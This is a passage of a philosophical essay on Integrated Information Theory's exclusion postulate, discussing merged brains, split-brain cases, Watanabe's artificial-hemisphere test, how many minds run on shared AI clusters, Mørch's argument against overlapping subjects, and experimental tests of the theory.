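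Tononi and Koch do not think behaviour could settle such cases. They propose to test IIT first on people, who can report what they experience, and then to extend it to animals and machines. But in people, function and wiring change together. Anaesthesia weakens the connections in the cortex and also stops the cortex from doing its usual work. A functionalist can therefore explain the loss of consciousness as well as IIT can, and evidence from human brains alone does not show which explanation applies to a chip. As Koch notes in Scientific American, the two dominant theories, IIT and global workspace theory, reach opposing conclusions about engineered artefacts.

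### Counting minds on a shared cluster

Functionalism has its own difficulty with clusters, because conversations share chips. Companies process many users' chats together to save time, so the same circuits work on a fragment of each in quick succession or in parallel. A large model may also be spread over several chips. If 64 people chat with a model that runs on eight accelerators, all eight chips work on every chat.

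The philosopher Derek Shiller examines this arrangement in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that the computations behind a single chat would give rise to consciousness if a machine ran them alone, and asks what happens when the machine interweaves them with others. He uses debates about personal identity to develop two answers. The first is that many minds can exist interwoven in one cluster, so the example might contain 64. The second is that at most one mind can exist there, however many people are chatting. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

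Merging Hans and Christof would join two physical systems, whereas the chats in the cluster already share the same physical systems and normally don't influence each other. Someone who counts separate lines of cause and effect at the level of the program will find 64 chats, but someone who counts the physical systems that do the computing will find it hard to separate them. IIT gives a definite answer, that there are many tiny complexes and none of them is a chat, but it does so by ignoring what a functionalist wants to count.

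Shiller has also suggested a measure that lies between the two views, which he calls enbrainment. It is the degree to which dedicated parts of the hardware carry out the main parts of an algorithm. The human brain scores fairly high because different circuits serve different functions, while a program on a conventional computer does not, because the same processor does one job after another. He relates the idea to neuromorphic computing. A functionalist who accepted enbrainment as a condition for consciousness would care about hardware, as IIT's supporters do, but could still ignore Φ and the comparison between overlapping systems.

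For some purposes, we don't need to know how many subjects there are. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2025) defines digital minds as AI systems with observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, so one can estimate how many there will be without knowing whether any of them has experiences. But that estimate would be no guide to the number of subjects, which under IIT could be zero for every chat.

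### Joining a human hemisphere to a machine

Masataka Watanabe, a neuroscientist at the University of Tokyo, has proposed testing a machine for consciousness by connecting it to a human brain. *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014) starts from Sperry's split-brain patients. If each hemisphere can support its own stream of consciousness, an artificial hemisphere could replace one of them. Engineers would build a candidate mechanism for conscious vision into the device and connect it to the remaining hemisphere. The person would then find out whether they saw anything in the half of the visual field that the device handled.

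The type of connection is essential. A person with a retinal implant may see flashes of light, but this does not suggest that the implant is conscious, because the person's own brain does the seeing. Watanabe therefore wants the device to connect only as one hemisphere naturally connects to the other. The University of Tokyo page *Research and Development of Machine Consciousness* describes the two hemispheres as having a "master-master" relation in vision, meaning that neither is merely an input to the other. If a machine replaced one hemisphere and the person still saw both halves of the visual field, the machine would seem to be contributing experience of its own.

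Watanabe (2024), in *Creating Conscious Machines*, calls this "seeing for ourselves". It has an advantage over asking a chatbot whether it is conscious, because the reports come from someone who has been conscious all along. Tononi and Koch list a similar experiment among the tests of their own theory, asking whether a person's experience would change if and only if a neuromorphic microcircuit became part of their major complex.

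The test still has the weakness that appeared when a recording replaced Hans. Suppose a person has kept their left hemisphere, which speaks, and engineers have built two artificial right hemispheres, one fully neuromorphic and the other a conventional computer that simulates it perfectly. Both send the same impulses through the same fibres at the same moments. The left hemisphere's neurons fire identically in both cases, so the person says the same words and later has the same memories. Under IIT, though, the neuromorphic device could merge with the left hemisphere into one subject that sees the whole scene, while the conventional one would leave a subject confined to the left hemisphere. Nothing the person says or remembers could reveal whether the two had merged.

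A report of full vision could also have an ordinary explanation. An artificial hemisphere might change what the natural one experiences without becoming part of the same subject, as in Koch's first stage of brain bridging. Pinto's two patients gave reports that crossed the midline even after complete cuts, so such reports are weak evidence of a second contributor to experience. A blank in half the visual field would be hard to interpret too, because the device might have supported experience but sent signals that the other hemisphere could not use.

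The test would be more useful for comparing mechanisms that send different signals. If a device with feedback produced clear vision and one without it produced only vague impressions, researchers would learn which kind of processing a human hemisphere can work with. That would be valuable for prosthetics even if it did not show where the experience occurred.

Watanabe also hopes to use the connection to transfer a person's mind to a machine. ResearchPod's *Are we on the verge of uploading human consciousness?* explains that he wants to avoid making a copy, which would leave the original person behind. Each natural hemisphere would first become consciously integrated with an artificial one, so the person's stream of consciousness would already extend into the machine before the link was cut. He relies on the idea that when surgeons sever a corpus callosum, the original stream continues as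 two streams and nobody dies.

According to a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, cutting the corpus callosum turns one subject into two. Merging each natural hemisphere with an artificial one still leaves two, each half biological. Separating the natural hemispheres from the artificial ones and joining the artificial ones to each other results in three: the two natural hemispheres and the new machine mind. The post raises the question of whether the original person survives.

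Under IIT, the number of subjects depends on the hardware. If the artificial hemispheres were neuromorphic and the links strong enough, the count could match the blog's, with one, two, two and then three main subjects. If they were programs on a cluster of conventional accelerators, no merger would occur in the second stage, and the two natural hemispheres would be the only sizeable subjects in the final stage. The machine would still remember the operation and might report that its consciousness had transferred smoothly.

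## Whether the merger verdict counts against the exclusion rule

The exclusion postulate changes IIT's verdict in nearly every case so far, with ordinary computer chips as the main exception. The table compares IIT as it stands with a version that drops only this postulate. In that version, any set of units with some integrated information is a subject, even if it overlaps other such sets.

| Case | Subjects with exclusion | Subjects without exclusion |
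|---|---|---|
| Hans and Christof talking, or joined by a few two-way wires | Two | Two, plus a faint one made of both |
| Hans and Christof joined by enough well-placed fibres | One | Hans, Christof and the pair |
| An intact brain | One main subject | The whole brain, each hemisphere and many other parts |
| A brain after a complete cut of the callosum | Two | Two, plus perhaps a faint one joined by deeper pathways |
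| The Hogan twins | Probably two | Two, plus probably a faint one across both brains |
| A cluster of ordinary accelerators | Many tiny ones | More tiny ones, but no mind the size of the cluster |

The last column leaves out an enormous number of smaller subjects inside each brain. The postulate doesn't affect what any neuron does, so nobody's words or behaviour would differ between the two versions. The choice between them therefore depends mostly on argument.

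### The objection from the merger

Someone who rejects exclusion because of Koch's thought experiment could put the case like this:

1. If the exclusion postulate is true, one more working fibre between Hans and Christof could replace two subjects with one.
2. That fibre changes almost nothing in either brain. Both men's neurons fire much as before, and both mouths go on saying the same things.
3. So small a change cannot end the experience of two subjects.
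4. Therefore, the exclusion postulate is false.

The argument is valid, and a supporter of IIT will find it hard to deny that such a fibre is possible in principle. The dispute is about whether so small a change could end two subjects' experience. This seems absurd partly because three strange things happen at once: one mind occupies two heads, it appears suddenly, and Hans's and Christof's own minds disappear.

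The exclusion rule is not responsible for IIT's prediction of a mind spanning two heads. Without the rule, that mind would appear much sooner, because any integrated information would be enough, and the first pair of wires running in opposite directions could provide some. The idea is not unique to IIT either, since anyone who thinks the corpus callosum makes one mind out of two hemispheres has some reason to expect that a similar bundle of connections could do the same for two people.

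The suddenness also has a more general source. Suppose there is always a definite number of subjects, with two when no fibres join the men and one when 200 million do. If engineers add the fibres one at a time, the number must change at some particular fibre, whichever theory is true. Schwitzgebel and Nelson avoid this by allowing the number to be indeterminate. Accepting overlap avoids the sudden loss of Hans and Christof, because they never stop being subjects. A new subject still appears at some particular fibre, but it starts with hardly any integrated information.

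Under exclusion, two fully conscious subjects cease to exist at the same moment. The amount of experience could also jump, because the merger happens when the pair's φ_s exceeds each man's, and the pair's Φ may then be much higher or lower than theirs. Supporters of the theory have accepted such results before. *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem* lists several, including the sensitivity of consciousness to tiny changes in a system and a minimal experience in an electron.

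Exclusion itself accounts only for the disappearance of Hans and Christof as subjects. IIT does not settle whether they also cease to exist as people, so the objection has to be that exclusion leaves a healthy, waking brain with no experience of its own. The same complaint is behind Blackmon's placement argument, in which two physically identical systems differ in consciousness because of what surrounds them. Anyone persuaded by that argument already has a reason to reject exclusion, and a good answer to it would also apply to Hans and Christof.

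The merger does make the complaint more vivid. Few people have a firm opinion about whether their right hemisphere is a subject, but almost everyone is sure that a man who is awake and talking is one. But that confidence is based entirely on people whose brains are not connected to anyone else's, so it is a weaker guide to Hans's condition after the operation than it seems.

### From definite experience to a single subject

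IIT's main defence of exclusion is that experience is definite. In an example from Albantakis and colleagues, someone who wakes up and sees a bedroom does not experience only its left half, nor do they also experience the wall behind their head.

One could object that experience is often vague. For example, a person who glances at a speckled hen sees no definite number of specks. Mørch thinks IIT can answer that the person may be having a definite experience of an indefinite number of specks. Like Chalmers before her, she finds the step from axiom to postulate much weaker, because a whole with a definite border can have parts with definite borders too, as France and its regions do.

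Moon (2019), in *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia*, tries to repair the step from the exclusion axiom to the exclusion postulate. He notes that some other postulates follow more naturally from their axioms. For example, if the neurons that contribute to an experience produced no information, nothing would explain why the experience is informative. But those neurons could do several things at once while the experience stayed definite, so exclusion needs its own argument.

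Moon supposes that a mechanism, a group of units inside a conscious system, contributes in two different ways at the same time. If both contributions go into one experience, the same patch of someone's visual field might be both red and blue. If they go into two experiences, these share a physical basis and will blend, as when a person with synaesthesia hears colours. Moon takes both results to violate the axiom, and concludes that each mechanism makes a single contribution.

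The claim about a single experience is plausible, but Hans and the pair would have two experiences, and in that case Moon assumes what a defender of overlap denies. Two experiences can depend on the same neurons without conflicting. A shared neuron could contribute one thing to a definite experience of Hans's and something else to a definite experience of the pair's, just as a neuron in both twins' complexes could contribute differently to each twin's experience.

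Bayne (2018), in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness*, argues more broadly that each of the theory's five axioms is either not self-evident or too weak to constrain a theory. Exclusion could fail in either way, depending on how one reads it. The claim that an experience has borders is hard to deny, but it does not rule out overlapping experiences. The stronger claim that no other experience occurs anywhere within the same neurons would rule them out, but nobody can discover this by introspection.

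Blackmon explains why introspection cannot rule out other subjects in the same brain. Someone who looks inward and finds no other subject has learned only that they don't experience one, and nobody experiences other people's minds directly either. If several subjects shared a brain, each might look inward and report being alone. They would work together too closely to treat one another as separate beings. One might receive the results of another's thinking and feel that an idea had just come to it.

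Blackmon is right that failing to notice other subjects is no evidence against them, though it is no evidence for them either. The same difficulty affects any direct test of the rule. Michael Cerullo, in *The Problem with Phi*, calls exclusion untestable and asks how anyone could know that they were part of another conscious entity. A supporter of IIT can reply that anyone who is conscious is not part of a larger complex, but that reply assumes the rule and so can't support it.

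### Counting causes and entities

Tononi and Koch also defend the exclusion rule by appealing to Occam's razor. They argue that it is simpler to accept one cause-effect structure for a set of neurons than many overlapping ones "whose existence would make no further difference". If Christof's neurons already produce their effects as part of the pair, a separate subject made of the same neurons would add no further effects.

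Moon points out that under Occam's razor we should accept as few causes as we can, which may still be more than one. Mørch adds that the principle rules out needless extra entities, and the parts of a thing are not extra in that sense. Blackmon compares this to a cake, which doesn't get smaller if we refuse to acknowledge its left and right halves. A one-kilogram cake has two half-kilogram halves, and it would be a mistake to add them to the whole and get two kilograms. We can avoid that mistake without denying that the halves have mass.

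The analogy works for causes, but less well for experiences. If Hans has a toothache and the pair has another, there may be two pains, and someone who cared about suffering would want to count both. Whether overlap involves double counting therefore depends on whether overlapping subjects share their experiences or each have their own. Mørch's new argument and the moral problem with overlap also depend on this.

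IIT 4.0 relies on a principle of maximal existence instead. When sets of units overlap, the complex is the set with the greatest claim to exist as one entity, as measured by φ_s. Albantakis and colleagues argue that if having the highest φ_s is the reason to grant existence to one set, it is also the reason to deny existence to overlapping sets.

That conclusion follows, but a critic can reject the condition. Perhaps a set exists as one entity because it is irreducible, meaning that its φ_s is above zero. Sets with lower positive scores would then exist too, though to a lesser degree, just as a hill on the side of a mountain is still a hill. We can use the principle to choose among the candidates only once we have agreed that just one of them can exist.

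Exclusion is harder to remove than it first appears, however, because the theory also uses it for other purposes. Albantakis and colleagues use it to choose the cause and effect states that a system specifies, the parts of its inner structure, and the scale at which to describe its units. Anyone who drops it only for overlapping sets of neurons needs a reason to keep it for overlapping scales. Otherwise, the same cortex might have one subject at the scale of neurons, another at the scale of molecules, and others at time steps of a millisecond or a minute.

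### Mørch's argument from the nature of subjects

Mørch agrees with the critics that IIT's own defence of exclusion fails, but she thinks the rule is right. In a draft on PhilArchive, last edited in June 2025, she offers a new argument against overlap, based on one by the philosopher Gregory Miller (2018). Her argument doesn't depend on IIT, so if it succeeds, every theory of consciousness has to rule out overlap.

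She begins with a possible new axiom, that no unified experience has a part unified in the same way as the whole. Everything a person sees, hears and feels at a given moment belongs together, and a border separates it from what other people experience. The things the person sees also form a group, but no such border surrounds them, because the person experiences them together with the sounds and feelings.

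To show that this is true of all possible experiences, Mørch asks what a subject is. On the substantive view, associated with Descartes, a subject is a thing distinct from its experiences. On the deflationary view, associated with Hume, a subject is just a bundle of unified experiences, meaning experiences that occur together in a single point of view.

The substantive view allows overlap because, if subjects are distinct from experiences, two of them can have the same experience, just as two people can own the same house. Neither would necessarily notice the other. But Mørch thinks we have little reason to believe in such subjects. As Hume observed, nobody who looks inward finds a subject in addition to the experiences. The deflationary view also explains the unity of experience without one. She adds that giving one experience two substantive subjects would be even less economical than giving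 it one.

Her argument against overlap on the deflationary view has five steps, here with Hans as the smaller subject:

1. A subject is a set of experiences that are (a) unified with each other and (b) not unified with any other experience.
2. Suppose that the pair has experiences A, B and C, and that Hans, who is part of the pair, has only A and B.
3. For the pair to be a subject, A and B must be unified with C.
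4. For Hans to be a subject, A and B must not be unified with C.
5. This is a contradiction, so Hans and the pair cannot both be subjects.

Condition (b) rules out incomplete bundles. If A, B and C are unified with each other and also with a fourth experience, D, the subject has all four, and ABC is only part of what it experiences.

A defender of overlap could say there are two kinds of unity, one that binds Hans's experiences and another that binds the pair's. Mørch replies that we know of only one kind and can't imagine what another would be like. Miller suggested that unity might be relative to a subject, so that A and B are complete for Hans but incomplete for the pair. Mørch thinks this treats subjects as something over and above their experiences, which would bring back the substantive view.

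Roelofs offers the most developed alternative, which keeps condition (a) and drops (b). On this view, every unified group of experiences is a subject, including everything a person sees, or everything they see minus one tiny patch. Roelofs makes this easier to accept by adding that most of these groups are subjects only in a minimal sense, since they lack the coherent psychology of a person. Mørch argues that (b) belongs in the definition because nobody can conceive of a bundle that meets both conditions without there being a subject, whereas it is easy to conceive that one's visual experiences have no subject of their own. She doesn't rely on how strange Roelofs's view sounds, because that would beg the question against overlap.

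### Testing Mørch's argument

Condition (b) is stronger than Mørch's reason for it requires. In her example, ABC is incomplete because D is unified with all three of its members. To exclude such cases, it would be enough to require that no further experience is unified with *every* member of the set. On the partial unity view of the Hogan twins, both girls feel the same stroke on the cheek, each together with control over a different arm, but the two feelings of control are not unified with each other. Under the weaker condition, each girl's pair of experiences is complete, so the twins can be two subjects who share an experience, and partial unity would involve no contradiction.

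The weaker condition still rules out Hans as a subject inside the pair, because C is unified with both A and B. Mørch's argument is therefore more secure against a subject contained in a larger one than against two subjects that share only some of their experiences. Koch's merger is a case of containment, at least if the pair has all of Hans's experiences and some others.

That condition may not hold, however. The argument is about overlapping experiences, but the exclusion postulate is about overlapping neurons, and neurons can overlap without experiences overlapping. If IIT dropped exclusion, Hans's experience would be the cause-effect structure of his own complex, calculated with Christof's neurons fixed in the background. The pair's experience would be a different structure, calculated over both brains. Hans's toothache and the pair's toothache would depend on many of the same neurons,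 but they would be two pains. There would be no contradiction, because no experience would have to be both unified and not unified with another.

To get from her conclusion to the exclusion postulate, Mørch needs the further premise that subjects who share neurons must share experiences. She passes over this step quickly, writing that if unified experiences cannot contain one another, physical systems with unified experience cannot either.

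Even if Mørch's argument succeeded completely, it would not establish Koch's prediction. If two overlapping systems cannot both be conscious, Hans and Christof could still always remain subjects, without the pair ever becoming a subject, however many fibres join them. Putnam's condition on what can feel pain would give that result. Mørch accepts that other theories could select the largest system, the most complex one or perhaps the smallest. Selecting the system with the highest φ_s depends on the principle of maximal existence, which her argument doesn't support.

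It is also doubtful that her claim could be one of IIT's axioms. Oizumi and colleagues describe an axiom as a self-evident truth about consciousness that needs no proof. Mørch's claim may look self-evident to someone who examines their own experience, but her argument that it holds universally depends on a disputed theory of what subjects are. Tononi and Koch leave open whether their list of axioms is valid and complete, so they could still adopt her argument as an ordinary philosophical defence of the postulate.

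### What it would cost to drop the rule

Without exclusion, each brain would contain an astronomical number of subjects, as Blackmon concedes. Suppose someone's complex includes a hundred neurons, any combination of which could be missing while the rest remained integrated. That gives 2¹⁰⁰ overlapping sets, or about 10³⁰ subjects, each with nearly the same experience. The problem of the many is a similar puzzle in philosophy. A cloud without one of its droplets would still be a cloud, so there seem to be countless clouds wherever there is one.

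Global workspace theory faces the same multitude of subjects, but IIT without exclusion implies even more, because it sets no minimum level of Φ for consciousness. Mørch, citing Koch's earlier work for the smaller systems, writes that neurons and the molecules in them would be subjects, as would society, the planet and the galaxy.

Some philosophers think this would have absurd moral consequences. Jonathan Simon (2018) argues that if minds can overlap, people with more neurons contain more minds and so have higher moral status. On the figures above, one extra dispensable neuron would double the number of subjects in someone's head. If each counted equally, a doctor with one dose of painkiller would have to give it to the patient with the extra neuron, even if the other patient's pain was far worse.

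Luke Roelofs and Jeff Sebo (2024) reply that perhaps only experiences matter morally, and not how many subjects have them. If 10³⁰ overlapping subjects share one toothache, there is still only one toothache to relieve. Mørch accepts that this reply weakens Simon's argument.

This works only if the subjects share the same experience. Defenders of overlap can most simply escape Mørch's contradiction by saying that overlapping subjects each have their own experiences, but then there are 10³⁰ toothaches and Simon's problem returns. If the subjects share one toothache, the moral problem goes away but the contradiction comes back, unless Roelofs is right that any unified group of experiences counts as a subject. So defenders of overlap need either his minimal notion of a subject or a way to count pains that does not depend on how many neurons a brain can do without.

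Exclusion also has odd moral consequences. Suppose that Hans and Christof both have toothache when the last fibre joining their brains starts to work. Two suffering subjects become one, although the men's teeth haven't changed and their brains have barely changed. The new subject might suffer more or less than either man did. If only the number of sufferers mattered, a hospital could halve that number by joining its patients' brains in pairs, but most people would think this much worse than treating them.

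Exclusion also does not always leave one subject in each body. *Gut consciousness* applies the rule to the nervous system of the gut, whose neurons connect more densely with one another than with the brain. If the gut and brain form a single complex, the gut's neurons contribute to the person's experience and have none of their own. If they form separate complexes, the rule allows a second subject in the abdomen, because the complexes do not overlap. Whether the gut's neurons have enough integrated information for this is an open question.

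A theory that gave up exclusion would also need another answer to the boundary problem, the question of what fixes the limits of a conscious being at each moment. *Taking Time Seriously in Tononi's Integrated Information Theory* draws on Alfred North Whitehead's process philosophy and proposes replacing IIT's answer with one based on the passage of time, which would add a time axiom to the theory. Blackmon's answer is that every integrated system has its own limits and none is privileged. That is consistent, but it gives readers no way to find out which of these systems they are.

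### How far the evidence for the theory reaches

Tononi and Koch's general reply to people who find IIT's verdicts incredible is that researchers should trust the theory in cases where nobody can report their experience, once it has passed its tests on people who can.

Tononi defended the theory in this way against the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that a simple grid of XOR gates, if large enough, could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted this, and argued that common sense can't overrule a fundamental theory of consciousness.

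Scientists often reason like this. Astronomers, for example, use physics tested in laboratories to work out what happens inside stars. But the tests have to support the part of the theory that produces the surprising verdict, which in the case of Hans and Christof is the exclusion postulate.

Most of the evidence for IIT concerns integration, including the minor role of the cerebellum in consciousness, the effects of cutting the corpus callosum, and the perturbational complexity index. Cerullo argues that even this evidence does little to support IIT in particular. He invented a rival, Circular Coordinated Message Theory, which he does not think anyone should believe. It holds that consciousness is the amount of information travelling in loops through a system, and it gives the same results as IIT for the cerebellum and split brains.

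His rival theory is hard to test because he never defines its quantity precisely enough for anyone to calculate it. But he is right about what the data can distinguish, and his point applies directly to exclusion. A version of IIT that allowed overlap would assign each set of neurons the same Φ as standard IIT does, and would give the same explanation of why a cerebellum adds little.

The best-known experimental test of IIT has the same limitation. Supporters of IIT and of global workspace theory agreed on opposing predictions in advance, and the Cogitate Consortium published the results in *Nature* in 2025. Its researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. Areas at the back of the cortex carried information about an image for as long as it was visible, as IIT predicted. IIT also predicted that these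 areas would stay synchronised, but they did not. Global workspace theory did no better, because the burst of activity that its supporters expected when an image disappeared was mostly absent.

These were real tests, and IIT failed one of them. But the predictions concerned where activity occurs in one brain and how long it lasts. If exclusion were false, the back of the cortex could still be the most conscious part of the brain, larger sets that included frontal areas would be conscious to a lesser degree, and the volunteers would have seen and reported the same things.

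In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. They argued that the experiments had tested only side claims, many of which other theories share, and not the theory's core. They also pointed to IIT's implications, such as consciousness in an inactive grid of logic gates.

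The label is too harsh for a theory whose supporters publicly committed to a prediction that then failed. But the complaint that the theory's core remains untested is fair, and exclusion is a good example. Birch, in *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II*, describes IIT as an outlier, very different in type and aims from computational theories like the global workspace. Experiments that compare the two therefore tend to focus on the few questions about brain activity on which both make predictions.

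Merker, Williford and Rudrauf (2021), in *The integrated information theory of consciousness*, argue that Φ measures how effectively a varied network spreads information throughout itself, rather than consciousness. They object that IIT therefore implies that power grids, gene networks and social networks are conscious. Exclusion partly answers this objection for social networks, since a network that includes its users would be conscious only if its Φ were higher than that of every user. It doesn't help with power grids, which don't obviously overlap with any system that has a higher Φ.

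Another criticism, the unfolding argument, extends the problem of the two tollbooth circuits to every network with high integrated information. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* explains that each such network has a functional equivalent with a different Φ, so no experiment that relies on behaviour or reports can show that the difference matters to consciousness. Exclusion is even harder to test, because people who accept it and people who reject it can agree about the network, its wiring and the Φ of every part, and still disagree about how many subjects it contains.

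The split-brain results that Koch cited in 2026 do not settle this either. Under exclusion, one subject becomes two when the callosum is weak enough. If subjects can overlap, each hemisphere was a subject all along, and only the subject spanning both hemispheres fades. If surgeons cooled and rewarmed a patient's callosum, the patient might remember two separate experiences, but both accounts would predict that.

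If researchers ever learn to calculate φ_s for parts of a living cortex, they may be able to test exclusion indirectly. They could check whether what people report always matches the contents of the set of neurons with the highest φ_s, and never those of a slightly larger or smaller set. A consistent match would be some evidence for exclusion, because overlap alone doesn't explain why people would always describe that set and not one of the many others. A defender of overlap could answer that this set has the best connections to the areas that control speech. To rule that out, researchers would have to find a set with better connections to those areas but a lower φ_s, and see whether the person described that set or the one with the highest φ_s.
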